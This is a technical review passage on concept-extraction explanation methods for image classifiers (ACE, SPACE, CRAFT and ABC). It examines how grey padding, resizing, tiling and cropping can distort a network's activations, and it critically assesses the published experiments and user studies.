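These results describe the networks of 2021 and 2022, and ResNet-50 is a poor guide to later CNNs. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models* (2024), Malik, Shamshad and colleagues blacked out random patches in 5,000 ImageNet photographs. Their results have ten rows for nine levels of removal. The first row is almost identical for both patch sizes, so it must refer to intact images. On that reading, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 96.7% to 2.4% when half of the 16-pixel patches were black. The accuracy of ConvNeXt-B, a newer and larger CNN, fell only from 97.8% to 88.8%, close to the 89.2% of the transformer ViT-B.

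So the bias is not a fixed property of convolution. The comparison doesn't separate architecture from size or training, and exposure to erased patches during training could account for some of the gain, as random cutout did for Sauter and colleagues. ConvNeXt-B's accuracy with half the image black also dropped from 88.8% with patches 16 pixels wide to 58.1% with patches 8 pixels wide. The smaller patches covered the same total area but created more artificial edges and left smaller visible pieces.

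No comparable set of figures from 2025 or 2026 seems to exist for newer classifiers.

### Repairing the network or its output

CLIP is a network trained to match images with captions, so it can classify an image into any categories someone can name. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation with Mask-adapted CLIP*, used it to label segments. They cropped each segment's bounding box, blanked the pixels outside the segment and resized the result. ACE prepares its segments in nearly the same way.

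Liang and colleagues scored the labels by mean intersection over union, which averages the Jaccard similarity between predicted and true areas across categories. Even with perfect, hand-drawn segments, CLIP reached only 20.1% on a benchmark with 150 categories. Imperfect, machine-made segments with perfect labels reached 66.5%, so labelling limited the score more than segmentation did. Crops that kept the background scored only 13.8%, so blank areas can't be the only cause of the poor labelling. They suspect that neighbouring objects in these crops make it harder for CLIP to label the right one.

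To remedy this, they fine-tuned CLIP (continued its training) on 440,000 blanked segments paired with nouns from image captions. With machine-made segments, CLIP's own score rose from 14.3% to 25.1%. Fine-tuning instead on hand-made labels from just 171 categories lowered the full segmentation system's score on a harder, 847-category benchmark from 7.3% to 5.3%. *High-Quality Mask Tuning Matters for Open-Vocabulary Segmentation* (2024) likewise found that tuning on limited segmentation data disrupted the similarities between CLIP's representations and led to overfitting.

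Changing the network doesn't matter to someone who only wants labelled segments, but for someone who wants an explanation, fine-tuning has the same drawback as retraining with cutout. It changes the weights, so the same tyre produces different activations, the concept vectors change direction, and the gradients of the class score change too. If a factory's inspection network relies on the background of a casting, a fine-tuned copy may rely on it less, and the copy's concepts would then hide the fault in the network on the production line. The same objection applies to the ResNet that Jain and colleagues retrained with half of the image patches blacked out, although its predictions became far more stable.

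Liang and colleagues also tested replacing the tokens of fully blank patches with learned ones, which leaves CLIP's weights unchanged. This raised the full system's score on the 150 categories from 21.8% to 26.5%, compared with 28.8% for fine-tuning. But because training optimizes these tokens to improve the labels, they are a better filler for segmentation and not guaranteed to be neutral.

A more recent correction leaves the whole network untouched and adjusts only its output. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, measured the bias as the divergence between the classes predicted for blanked and for intact images:

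bias = Σ_c q(c) · ln(q(c) / p(c))

Here p(c) is the share of intact images assigned to class c, and q(c) is the share of blanked images assigned to it. If a classifier splits intact images equally between two classes but splits blanked images 78% to 22%, the bias is about 0.17. The MCal method replaces the logits z of a blanked image with Wz + b, where W and b are trained to make the corrected prediction match the one for the intact image.

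Tests of MCal used ViT-B/16, a transformer from 2020, and three sets of medical images. In one example, blacking out irrelevant parts of a brain scan changed the prediction from "tumor" to "healthy" even though the tumor was still visible, so transformers that receive black patches can show the bias too. On one of the image sets, MCal reduced the bias from 0.170 to 0.009. Hiding the blank patches from self-attention, which is equivalent to dropping their tokens, reduced it only to 0.150, so token dropping can't be relied on to remove the bias in every case.

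Sridhar and colleagues conclude that the bias is often superficial, since MCal, a linear correction of the outputs, reduces it. The result does suggest that the logits often still contain the evidence from the image, but in a shifted form. However, their measure compares only class frequencies, so a network that swapped all its "tumor" and "healthy" predictions could still score zero. MCal is also trained to reproduce the original prediction even when the decisive region is hidden, so it could obscure a real dependence on that region. Its use for concept discovery is limited because ACE clusters activations from inside the network, which MCal does not change.

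### From scattered holes to a lone segment

Isolating a single segment removes more of the image than most of these experiments did. The tyre covers 2% of its photograph, so masking everything else leaves an area equal to about four of the 196 patches. In the tests by Malik and colleagues, ConvNeXt-B's accuracy was 33.7% with 90% of the patches black, and the best network, the transformer Swin-B, reached 53.5%. Dropping tokens doesn't avoid the problem. *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (2022) compared several ways of removing patches, including hiding them from self-attention, and found that without fine-tuning these methods became unreliable as more patches were removed.

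ACE's enlargement reduces the blank share to 21% for the tyre and 44% for the segment of zebra flank. The second figure is in the range where ResNet-50's features had lost most of their correlation with the originals. But blacking out half of the patches at random creates roughly 2,900 pixels of straight artificial edge in a 224-pixel image, whereas the tyre, stretched to fill the same input, has a single curved outline of about 700 pixels. Padding a segment therefore probably produces weaker edge effects than Jain and colleagues saw, and there is no reason to expect crossword predictions. The same mechanism still applies, because the classifier treats the fill and outline as content, but the size of the effect in their experiments does not carry over to padded segments.

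Success also has to be judged differently for segments. A network should still classify a flatworm correctly when some of the background is missing, but a piece of asphalt cut from a photograph of a police van has no correct label among the network's classes. The natural test is to compare the segment's activations on its own with those of the same region within the whole photograph. No published study seems to have done this for padded, stretched segments.

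Two papers come close to measuring the effect of hiding a segment's surroundings with fill at a fixed scale. *Beyond Semantics* (2026) takes two overlapping crops of a photograph, so that the same patches have different surroundings and positions, and measures how much CLIP's features change on the shared part. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) enlarges a rectangular crop that covers about 10% of a photograph and checks whether its tokens still match the right region of the full image. The second test would need only a small extension. For each segment, one could run the enlarged rectangle once with the segment's real surroundings and once with grey in their place. The difference between the two matches would give the effect of the fill.

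## SPACE: when resizing changes what a feature means

Besides adding grey fill, ACE enlarges segments, and the enlargement alone can make some classifiers treat a harmless feature as a defect. Posada-Moreno and colleagues developed SPACE (Scale-Preserving Automatic Concept Extraction) for quality control in factories, where the camera often photographs every part from the same position. A hole six pixels wide then has the same real width in every photograph, so a network can learn to accept holes of one size and reject holes of another.

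The SPACE paper raises two objections to ACE. First, stretching a segment by interpolation changes the width of a hole before the network processes it. Second, SLIC's borders follow edges, which may be the feature that matters in quality control. If a border runs along a crack, the padding replaces one side of the crack with an artificial edge.

### Slicing, selecting and tiling

SPACE keeps ACE's overall plan but changes nearly every step:

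1. Cut each image of the class into a grid of n × n square slices.
2. Keep the slices that a saliency map marks as most important, 10% of them in the experiments.
3. Repeat each remaining slice n times across and n times down, which fills the network's input without enlarging anything.
4. Run the network on these tiled images and cluster their activations.
5. Compute a TCAV score for each cluster, using tiled slices from the other classes as comparison images.

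The slice borders ignore the content of the image, so they don't follow edges, and a square slice needs no padding.

The saliency map comes from Grad-CAM, a method that weights the channels of a convolutional layer by their influence on the class score and adds them up into a map of important regions. SPACE applies it to the whole image, so the cutting can't affect this step. The score of a slice is

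ψ = (sum of the saliency in the slice) / (number of its pixels with saliency above zero)

Because of this division, a small, intense spot scores higher than a large, faint one. A slice with 100 pixels at 0.9 scores 0.9, while a slice with 3,000 pixels at 0.3 scores 0.3, although its total saliency is ten times as large. This suits small defects, but any feature that Grad-CAM misses never reaches the clustering step.

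Before clustering, SPACE uses principal component analysis (PCA) to reduce each set of activations to 30 numbers that capture most of the variation. It then applies OPTICS, an algorithm that finds dense groups of points. Unlike k-means, OPTICS doesn't require the number of clusters in advance, and it can leave outliers unclustered.

### A six-pixel hole, enlarged and tiled

Suppose a 224-pixel photograph of a casting shows a round hole 6 pixels wide, and a 4×4 grid divides the photograph into 56-pixel slices. Enlarging the slice with the hole to the full input size makes the hole 24 pixels wide. Tiling the slice to fill the input instead keeps the hole at 6 pixels but repeats it sixteen times.

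| | Original photograph | Slice enlarged | Slice tiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of holes | 1 | 1 | 16 |
| Width of each hole | 6 pixels | 24 pixels | 6 pixels |
| Share of the input that is hole | 0.06% | 0.9% | 0.9% |

If the factory treats holes under 10 pixels wide as pinholes and wider ones as drilled openings, enlarging the slice makes its pinhole look like a drilled opening. Tiling the slice keeps the pinhole at its original size, and the signal still covers sixteen times as much of the input as before. But the network now receives a regular grid of sixteen pinholes, which no real casting has.

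The grid can also cut through the feature. A hole at a random position in this photograph has about a one in eight chance of being crossed by a slice border. Tiling doesn't restore the hole, because it joins the cut edge to the opposite edge of the same slice rather than to the rest of the hole.

### Comparison images with the same seams

ACE compares stretched segments with whole photographs, whereas SPACE prepares the concept set and the comparison set the same way. It cuts a random slice from each image of the other classes and tiles it like the concept's slices. If tiling shifts the activations of both sets equally, that shift cancels out of the concept activation vector.

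The cancellation is rarely exact, because the seams depend on what a slice shows. If brightness rises from 100 to 102 across a slice of flat metal, each vertical seam is a barely visible jump of 2, while a rise from 100 to 140 across a shaded edge produces a jump of 40. For a concept made up of shaded edges, the vector would therefore still encode some of the seams.

Even so, matched comparison sets are probably the most useful idea in SPACE, because they don't depend on tiling and would also work for ACE's segments. But they can't help with the clustering, which uses no comparison images.

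### Concrete, metal nuts, leather and castings

Posada-Moreno and colleagues trained three CNNs (VGG-16, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121) ten times each on photographs of cracked and uncracked concrete. They did the same with photographs of metal nuts, some with coloured marks, and, in an appendix, with photographs of leather, some with red marks. Every network classified at least 98% of its test images correctly.

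They then ran ACE and SPACE on all the networks, looked at each concept's examples, and labelled the concept "aligned" if the examples showed the feature that defines the class. The table gives the average share of aligned concepts. The ACE column uses the standard combination of 15, 50 and 80 superpixels, which did better than any single setting in every row but the last, where 15 superpixels alone reached 15%. The SPACE column gives the range over grids from 4×4 to 8×8 for concrete and from 5×5 to 8×8 for the others.

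| Dataset | Network | ACE | SPACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | DenseNet-121 | 45% | 94–100% |
| Concrete | ResNet-18 | 63% | 86–89% |
| Concrete | VGG-16 | 83% | 87–95% |
| Metal nuts | DenseNet-121 | 36% | 43–100% |
| Metal nuts | ResNet-18 | 23% | 70–100% |
| Metal nuts | VGG-16 | 37% | 57–100% |
| Leather | DenseNet-121 | 9% | 53–100% |
| Leather | ResNet-18 | 11% | 13–45% |
| Leather | VGG-16 | 11% | 38–58% |

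SPACE's worst grid had a higher share of aligned concepts than ACE's best setting in all nine rows, but this measure favours methods that return few concepts. On the nuts with VGG-16, SPACE found 1.0 to 1.5 concepts per run, of which 0.7 to 1.0 were aligned, while ACE found 10.3, of which 3.8 were aligned. SPACE also discards 90% of the slices before clustering, including most of the background, which alone would raise its share. The people who assigned the labels had also designed SPACE, and its tiled squares are easy to tell from ACE's superpixels in grey boxes.

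A deeper problem is that "aligned" means matching a person's definition of the class. If a network relies on the background, a concept showing the background is a correct finding, but this measure counts it as a failure.

One VGG-16 network was trained on images of concrete, where cracks are the only feature that separates the two classes. It reached 99.9% accuracy, so a crack concept should have a high importance score. In each of two runs, SPACE found only one concept, cracks, with an importance score of 1.0. In three ACE runs, about 20% of the concepts showed cracks, and most of those had importance scores close to zero. An importance score near zero means that moving towards "crack" lowers the network's score for "cracked", which can't be right for this network.

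Posada-Moreno and colleagues blame ACE's failure on segmentation, padding and interpolation, but the comparison images could also be responsible. SPACE takes its comparison images only from sound concrete, while ACE, according to the paper, uses complete images from the dataset. If those included cracked concrete, many would show a crack across the whole frame, so the vector could point from "long crack" towards "short piece of crack" and away from the class. ACE clearly failed here, but we can't tell from this experiment how much of the failure came from resizing.

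The scores are also less decisive than they look. Both methods used the dense layer just before the softmax. If only a linear step separates that layer from the logit, the gradient is the same for every image, so each run's score must be exactly 0 or 1. ACE's highest score of 0.61 would then be an average over repeated runs, and SPACE's 1.0 would mean only that the directional derivative was positive in every run.

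The third main dataset came from an industrial partner and had 139 images of sound castings and 141 of defective ones, most of them with pinholes. SPACE cut the 900-pixel images into slices of 100 pixels in one run and 50 in another, and returned seven and eight concepts respectively. All but one in each run scored between 0.71 and 1.0. Concepts with pinholes were among the top two both times, but yellow lines along an edge and letters on the back of the part also scored high. An expert at the factory explained that the defective parts had come from a different mould, with a slightly different shape and different letters. The network may have reached its 100% accuracy on the test images partly by recognising the mould.

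ACE also found the yellow lines, but none of its concepts isolated the pinholes, so its results wrongly suggested that the network used only the lines. This case is the best argument for SPACE, because the expert could confirm the difference between the moulds without relying on any explanation method. There is no such confirmation that the pinholes mattered to the network. Painting over them in some test images and seeing whether the prediction changed would have tested this.

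None of these experiments isolates the effect of tiling, because SPACE also differs from ACE in the shape of the pieces, the saliency filter, the clustering algorithm and the comparison sets. Posada-Moreno and colleagues could have isolated it by running the same selected slices through the network twice, once tiled and once enlarged.

### Tiled images are unusual too

A 4×4 tiling of a 224-pixel input has three vertical and three horizontal seams, with a combined length of 1,344 pixels. That is nearly twice the length of the stretched tyre's outline in the earlier example, though a seam between two pieces of the same metal is usually much fainter than an edge against grey. An 8×8 tiling has 3,136 pixels of seams.

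Posada-Moreno and colleagues argue that a slice should produce much the same activations as it did in the original image, provided that it is larger than the receptive field needed for the important features. For positions with a receptive field r pixels wide, the share that touches no seam in a tiling of 56-pixel slices is

((56 − r + 1) / 56)²

This is 56% for a receptive field of 15 pixels, 22% for 31 pixels, and zero from 57 pixels upwards, so the argument works for early layers. But SPACE takes its activations from the end of the network, where receptive fields are hundreds of pixels wide and every position covers seams and several copies of the slice, although the pixels near the centre count most.

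The paper advises against using SPACE when the dataset already contains features similar to the seams, and describes such features as rare in quality control. Concrete may be an exception, since a straight seam between two shades of grey looks rather like a crack. One could test this by tiling slices of uncracked concrete and counting how often the network predicts "cracked", but the paper doesn't report such a test.

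Repetition also affects the pooling step, which averages each channel over the final grid. In an ordinary photograph, that average mixes an object with its surroundings, but in a tiled image, a feature that appears in one tile appears in all of them. The effect may resemble that of shrinking the image, which Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues (2019) tested on a ResNet-50 in *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy*. At 64 pixels instead of the usual 224, the network's final grid shrank from 7×7 to 2×2 positions. The share of pooled activations equal to zero rose from 0.5% to 29.8%, and the share above 2 rose from 1.2% to 11.9%. A tiled image still has 49 positions, but they repeat the content of a single slice, so its averages probably also include more zeros and more large values, outside the range on which the last layer was trained.

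Transformers might cope better with repetition, though SPACE's experiments used only CNNs. Bruce (2026) notes in *Spread Too Thin* that if every token appears exactly k times, each region's total weight in self-attention stays the same. Tiling doesn't quite meet this condition, because each copy carries different position information. The slices would also have to line up with the network's patches. With 16-pixel patches, 32-pixel slices line up but 56-pixel slices don't.

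### Does scale matter for photographs?

"Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations", which introduced ACE, uses photographs of everyday objects seen at many distances and assumes that ImageNet classifiers tolerate changes in size. They do, within limits that depend partly on their training. In the standard procedure that Touvron and colleagues analysed, each training image is a random crop covering between 8% and 100% of a photograph, enlarged to the input size. If the crop covers a share σ² of the photograph, all lengths in it grow by a factor of 1/σ, so a 25% crop doubles them. At test time the network receives nearly the whole photograph, so objects appear on average 0.80 times as large as in training.

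Even this small mismatch lowered accuracy. ResNet-50 classified 77.0% of test images correctly at 224 pixels, the image size used in training, and 78.4% at 288 pixels, where objects appeared closer to the size they had in training. Accuracy fell to 65.4% at 128 pixels and 29.4% at 64 pixels.

By the same formula, the smallest training crops are enlarged 3.6 times, and only about 4% of crops are enlarged more than three times. ACE's average superpixels were enlarged between 3.9 and 8.9 times. A blurry patch of fur enlarged nine times is therefore unusual input for the network, although large features are not entirely new to it, since a close-up photograph can show zebra stripes just as wide.

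Meynen, Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas (2023), in *Interpreting Deep Models by Explaining Their Predictions*, argued that several methods that resize patches, including ACE, give the network patterns at sizes and aspect ratios very different from those in training, so the results may not reflect what it has learned. They did not measure the effect, and avoided it by taking activations from complete images.

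More recent work confirms that classifiers are still sensitive to scale, but that more accurate ones are less so. Kirupakaran (2026), in *Image-Scale Robustness and Visual Recognition Performance*, shrank the input to 20 ImageNet classifiers and recorded the smallest scale at which each kept a fixed share of its accuracy. This scale had a correlation of −0.89 with the classifier's accuracy, and the fitted line falls from 0.66 at 76% accuracy to 0.56 at 84%.

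Kirupakaran also found almost no correlation (−0.003) between this tolerance and the stability of the network's internal features. Twenty networks are too few to rule out a moderate relation, but the result is another reason not to infer stable activations from correct labels.

Researchers have studied enlargement less. Bruce found that the accuracy of DeiT-S, a transformer trained on 224-pixel images, fell from 79.9% to 41.2% when the images were resized to 896 pixels. This is also a fourfold enlargement, but it gives the network sixteen times as many patches, which spreads its attention more thinly. Correcting for that recovered a median of a third of the lost accuracy across eleven transformers, so the spread of attention may explain only part of the loss. *Ill-Posed by Design* (2026) enlarged isolated objects by only 1.4 times and found that the median numerical estimates of 12 vision-language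 models did not change. Shrinking the objects to 0.6 times their size made five of the models less accurate.

Longon (2025), in *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18*, searched a CNN for channels that respond about equally to a small and a large version of the same pattern. At most 18% of the channels in any block passed the test, but the test covers only one way a channel could do this, and Longon calls the findings tentative.

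The older study, *On the Scale Invariance in State of the Art CNNs* (Graziani, Lompech and colleagues, 2021), used a linear formula to predict, from Inception-V3's activations, how much of a photograph an albatross filled. At "mixed_8", the layer that ACE uses, the formula explained 84% of the variation in size, more than at any other layer. Just before the softmax, it did worse than guessing the average. The choice of interpolation method made little difference to the network's predictions, so ACE's problem is the enlargement rather than the way it fills in the missing pixels.

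ACE therefore clusters its segments at a layer where size is easy to decode. Two pieces of the same zebra, one segmented with 15 superpixels and the other with 80, could fall into different clusters because resizing gives their stripes different widths. Moving to the last layer, as Posada-Moreno and colleagues did for both methods, might reduce this effect in a network trained on everyday photographs. A factory's inspection network, however, probably needs information about size up to its final decision.

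## CRAFT and ABC: rectangular crops that need no padding

A rectangular crop of a photograph has no blank area around it, so a network can process it without any fill colour. SPACE uses square slices for this reason and tiles them. *CRAFT* (Concept Recursive Activation Factorization; Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2023) instead enlarges square crops to the full input size. *Activation-Based Concept Extraction for Explainability in Image Classification* (Bianchi, Campi and colleagues, 2026) introduces Activation-Based Concepts (ABC), a method that crops rectangles of any proportions and leaves them at their original size.

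### CRAFT: enlarged squares, split into concepts

CRAFT starts with the images that the network assigns to a class, whatever their true label, so its concepts can also explain mistakes. In one example, a ResNet-50 labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the moon "shovel". CRAFT linked the error to the concepts of dirt and ski pants. People often wear ski pants when they shovel snow.

CRAFT cuts squares from these images and enlarges them to the input size. In the instructions for the published code, the squares are 64 pixels wide and the recommended minimum is 500 images. The example for the version in the DEEL research project's toolbox uses 80-pixel squares. CRAFT then runs the network on each square and averages every channel over the final grid, which leaves one vector per square and removes information about position.

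ACE sorts such vectors with k-means, which puts each segment in exactly one cluster. CRAFT uses non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which can divide a square among several concepts. Let A be a matrix with one row per square and one column per activation. NMF looks for two smaller matrices, U and W, that

minimise ½ ‖A − UWᵀ‖², with no negative numbers in U or W

Each column of W is a concept, expressed as a direction in activation space. Each row of U gives the amount of each concept in one square. The method requires non-negative activations, which many networks produce by setting negative values to zero.

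Suppose a layer has three activations, and the concepts are tyre, (4, 0, 2), and road, (0, 3, 1). A square with activations (3, 0.75, 1.75) is then exactly 0.75 tyre plus 0.25 road. K-means would have to assign it to one or the other. Because NMF can add concepts but not subtract them, each concept tends to represent a part of what the squares show. The solution may not be unique, and although Fel and colleagues report that results varied little between runs, they have no guarantee of this.

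NMF might also have helped with ACE's grey padding. A padded segment's average activations are roughly a mixture of content and grey, and NMF could have separated the grey into its own concept. CRAFT changes both the padding and the grouping, and either change could reduce the artifact, so comparing CRAFT with ACE can't separate their effects.

### Importance without comparison images

CRAFT also replaces the TCAV score. It multiplies each concept's coefficient by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations from the altered coefficients and records how the class logit Y changes. The importance of concept i is its total Sobol index, a measure from the statistics of sensitivity analysis:

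S(i) = E[ Var(Y | all random numbers except the one for i) ] / Var(Y)

This index is the share of the variance in the logit that involves concept i, alone or together with other concepts. If the last part of the network is linear, and the tyre and road concepts contribute 3 and 1 to the logit of an image, their indices are 0.9 and 0.1. A tyre concept that lowered the logit by 3 would also get 0.9, because the index does not depend on the sign of the contribution.

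CRAFT's main benefit for the problem of artifacts is that it needs no comparison images. It takes its directions from W, so unlike ACE's vectors, they can't reflect a mismatch between two image sets. In the code, the user also passes whole images to the importance step, so CRAFT measures the concepts' effect on ordinary photographs.

CRAFT's weak point is that its Sobol indices describe the network's response to UWᵀ, which only approximates the real activations. *FACE* tested CRAFT's reconstructions on images that a ResNet-34 had classified correctly. For the class "train", the network classified only 40% of the images correctly from the reconstructions. The square crops probably didn't cause the errors, because FACE also uses 64-pixel crops and its reconstructions kept every prediction correct. FACE adds a penalty for changing the network's predictions.

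### Are enlarged squares normal input?

Fel and colleagues argue that modern classifiers train on crops, so an enlarged square crop resembles their training images. Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, make the same argument for using CRAFT's concepts to compare two networks. Neither paper measures this resemblance, but it can be estimated from the usual training procedure.

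A 64-pixel square covers 8.2% of a 224-pixel image and is enlarged 3.5 times in each direction. Its area is barely above the 8% minimum for training crops in the procedure that Touvron and colleagues analysed. If all areas are equally likely, only about 0.2% of training crops in that procedure are as small. Chou (2026), in *You May Be Running the Wrong Inception Crop*, found that the standard TensorFlow version, whose default minimum is 5%, draws small crops more often than originally intended. By that version's formula, about 8% of training crops would be as small as CRAFT's squares.

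Even at 0.2%, ninety passes through a million photographs would include more than 100,000 of these crops, and no superpixels surrounded by grey. But some networks are trained with much larger crops. In Chou's experiments with a small vision transformer, the best minimum crop area was 25% or more for the shortest training runs and 5% or less for the longest. A network with a minimum of 25% would never be trained on a photograph enlarged more than twofold.

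CRAFT's squares are also blurrier than training crops of the same relative size. Training software usually crops the original photograph, while CRAFT crops an image already reduced to the network's input size. A training crop covering 8.2% of a 500×375 photograph contains about 15,300 pixels, while CRAFT's square contains 4,096, and both must fill a 224×224 input.

So square crops are much closer to normal input than ACE's padded segments, at least for networks trained on ImageNet in the usual way. The argument doesn't apply to a factory's inspection network trained on images at a fixed scale, where resizing the crop would enlarge a 6-pixel pinhole to 21 pixels.

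### What disappears and what remains

CRAFT's square crops have no fill colour or artificial outline, and they keep their aspect ratio because CRAFT stretches them equally in both directions. CRAFT still enlarges the crops, but all by the same factor, so zebra stripes of equal width stay equal. Enlargement is therefore less likely than in ACE to split one pattern into several concepts, although it may still shift every crop's activations away from those that the pattern produces in a whole photograph.

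Cropping also removes the square's surroundings. NMF then treats the square as an independent row, ignoring which squares were neighbours. In *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) criticise sparse autoencoders, a newer way to split activations into concepts, for a similar assumption, because concepts in different patches of a natural image are not independent.

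The square introduces a new problem because it rarely contains just one thing. The tyre from the earlier example, about 45 by 30 pixels in a 224-pixel image, fills 79% of ACE's padded box but only a quarter of a 64-pixel square. Road and bodywork fill the rest. This extra content is real, so the input stays natural, but it makes the concept more ambiguous.

NMF can separate the tyre from the road only if their proportions vary between crops. If every crop with a tyre also contained a wheel arch in the same proportion, NMF would merge the two into a single concept, and the importance score could not show which of them mattered. CRAFT has the opposite problem with large objects, which it has to break into pieces because it uses a single crop size.

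### People learn more from CRAFT than from ACE

Fel and colleagues tested whether explanations help people predict a network's output. In each of three rounds, participants saw five images with the network's predictions and an explanation, then predicted its output on seven new images without an explanation. The utility score is their average accuracy divided by that of people who received no explanation in any round, so a score of 1 means no benefit. The test cases were a biased classifier of huskies and wolves, a classifier of leaves that laypeople find hard to tell apart, and a classifier of two kinds of fox.

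| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT, concepts and heat maps | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

On huskies and wolves, people who saw CRAFT's full explanations predicted 94% of the classifier's outputs correctly, compared with 71% for ACE and 62% with no explanation. On the foxes, none of the explanations in the table helped.

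The fairest comparison is between ACE and CRAFT's concepts alone, because ACE provides no heat maps. CRAFT did better in all three cases, though each group had only 22 to 31 people. This is good evidence that CRAFT is more useful, but weak evidence about the effect of padding, since the methods also differ in how they group and score concepts. Participants may also find square photographs easier to read than irregular pieces on a grey background.

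A separate study with 73 people tested the recursive part of CRAFT, which refines a vague concept by taking the 10% of squares that contain it most and factorising their activations at an earlier layer. Participants saw five squares from one class and picked the one that belonged to a different concept. Guessing would be correct 20% of the time.

| Participants | Original concepts | Refined concepts |
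|---|---|---|
| 36 machine-learning experts | 70.2% | 74.8% |
| 37 others | 61.1% | 67.0% |

The improvement was statistically significant only for the non-experts. When asked whether a square fitted better with the refined or the original concept, both groups chose the refined one about 75% of the time. These scores are well below the 99% in ACE's intruder test, but the two studies used different images and different sets of choices, so comparing the scores doesn't show which method is better.

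A group of squares that looks coherent does not prove that the network learned a concept. Fel and colleagues also ran CRAFT on an untrained ResNet-50 with random weights, and it grouped the squares mainly by colour. They count this as a successful check, because the concepts differed sharply from those of the trained network. The colour grouping also means that some visual similarity within a concept can come from the pictures and the architecture alone.

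### ABC: crops chosen by the network's activations

CRAFT places its squares without regard to what they show. ABC uses the network's own activations to decide where to crop, and then processes each crop without resizing it:

1. Run the network on 500 whole images of a class and record the feature maps of the last convolutional layer.
2. For each image, cluster the maps that highlight similar regions and average each cluster. This leaves three to eight cluster maps, for example one for the wheels of a van and one for its lettering.
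3. Run SLIC on each cluster map at three resolutions. Choose the segment that best captures the highest 5% of the map's values while including little of the rest.
4. Crop the segment's bounding box from the original image, with everything inside it.
5. Run the network's convolutional layers on the crop at its own size and shape, and average each channel over the resulting grid.
6. Apply NMF to these averages.

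SLIC here divides a map of activations instead of the photograph, so a dark tyre and dark asphalt could fall into different segments if their activations differ.

ABC also chooses the number of concepts automatically. It tries values between 7 and 20 and keeps the one that gives the most similar activations within each concept. It then drops incoherent concepts and can merge near-duplicates. In the experiments, this left 4 to 12 concepts per class.

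### Why a convolutional network can accept any crop

A convolutional layer applies the same kernels at every position, so the grid can have almost any size. Only a later dense layer, which expects a fixed number of inputs, would force the crop into a standard shape. ABC stops before that point and averages each channel k over the H × W positions of the grid:

ā(k) = (1 / HW) · Σₚ f(k, p)

In a ResNet-50, a whole 224×224-pixel photograph produces a final grid of 7×7 positions, and a crop of 96×64 pixels produces one of 3×2. Averaging each channel over the grid gives 2,048 numbers in both cases, so NMF can compare them. Because the crop isn't resized, a groove two pixels wide stays two pixels wide, and a diagonal stripe keeps its angle. Bianchi and colleagues wanted to prevent resizing from putting tall and wide views of the same concept into different groups.

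But small inputs are unusual too. Before most of its larger convolutions, a CNN adds a border of zeros around the feature map so that the kernels can reach the edges. This border matters much more for a small image than for a large one. The table shows the share of positions at which a 3×3 kernel would overlap the border, for the four main grid sizes in a ResNet-50.

| Grid for the whole photograph | Share at the border | Grid for a 96×64 crop | Share at the border |
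|---|---|---|---|
| 56×56 | 7% | 24×16 | 20% |
| 28×28 | 14% | 12×8 | 38% |
| 14×14 | 27% | 6×4 | 67% |
| 7×7 | 49% | 3×2 | 100% |

ABC adds no padding, but the network's built-in zero padding makes up a larger part of the calculation. By the last stage, every position in the crop is next to these zeros.

The final average also covers only six positions instead of 49, so it smooths out less of the variation between them. The averages probably include more zeros and more unusually large values, as Touvron and colleagues found for shrunken images.

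The amounts of border padding and averaging vary with crop size, which could push a large and a small crop of the same pattern towards different concepts. CRAFT enlarges every square by the same amount, so ABC may replace a constant distortion with a variable one. Bianchi and colleagues don't report whether their concepts separate crops by size.

Artifacts could also enter at the scoring step. To compute its final concept vectors, ABC averages the activations of the 50 best crops for a concept and subtracts the average for 500 random ImageNet images, instead of using the NMF directions. If the random images are whole photographs at the usual size, any shift caused by small inputs affects only the crop average and ends up in the vector, as grey padding could in ACE. SPACE's solution, preparing the comparison images in the same way as the crops, would work here too.

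### Clearer concepts, similar fidelity

Bianchi and colleagues compared ABC with CRAFT in a matching game of 40 questions, half using ABC's concepts and half using CRAFT's. In each question, participants saw one example image and three groups of five images, and chose the group that represented the same concept as the example. They got one point for choosing the correct group, or half a point for choosing two groups if one was correct. The 216 participants included in the analysis, mostly university students, scored 94.9% on ABC's questions and 69.3% on CRAFT's.

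The difference is large, but it doesn't isolate the effect of resizing. ABC discards incoherent concepts and merges similar ones, while CRAFT used its default of ten concepts per class, some of which overlapped. If two of the three groups show nearly the same thing, people will sometimes choose the wrong one. Bianchi and colleagues suggest this overlap as an explanation, along with CRAFT's random placement of crops. As in ACE's user tests, the participants judged the pictures, not the activations.

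To test fidelity, meaning how well the explanations match what the network uses, the researchers removed concepts from 5,000 images in ten classes and tracked the class logit. They removed a concept by setting the pixels in the top 5% of its heat map to zero. In one test they removed concepts cumulatively, starting with the most important, and in another they removed each concept separately.

With both methods, removing concepts ranked as more important lowered the logit more. Removing ABC's top concept lowered it more on average than removing CRAFT's, but the curves were otherwise similar. They fit the abstract's description of ABC's fidelity as "comparable" better than they fit the poster, where Bianchi and colleagues list fidelity among the improvements over earlier methods.

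### Does this show that padding and resizing were harmful?

The ABC experiments provide evidence about resizing, which CRAFT does and ABC avoids, but not about padding, which CRAFT doesn't use. If enlarging the squares had badly distorted CRAFT's concepts, we would expect ABC to identify important regions much better, but it clearly did so only for the top concept. This is mild evidence that a uniform 3.5-fold enlargement does little harm in ImageNet classifiers.

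It is only mild because the harm from small inputs could have offset the harm from resizing. The methods also differ in where they crop, how many concepts they keep and how they score them. The removal test may also be too coarse to detect the difference, since two slightly different concept vectors can highlight nearly the same 5% of an image.

CRAFT may outperform ACE because ACE's padding is harmful, but the advantage could also have several other causes. A cleaner test would keep ABC's chosen segments, factorisation and scoring fixed and prepare each segment in three ways: the bounding box at its original size, the same box enlarged, and the enlarged box with grey around the segment. Comparing the first two versions would show the effect of resizing, and comparing the last two would show the effect of replacing the surroundings with grey.

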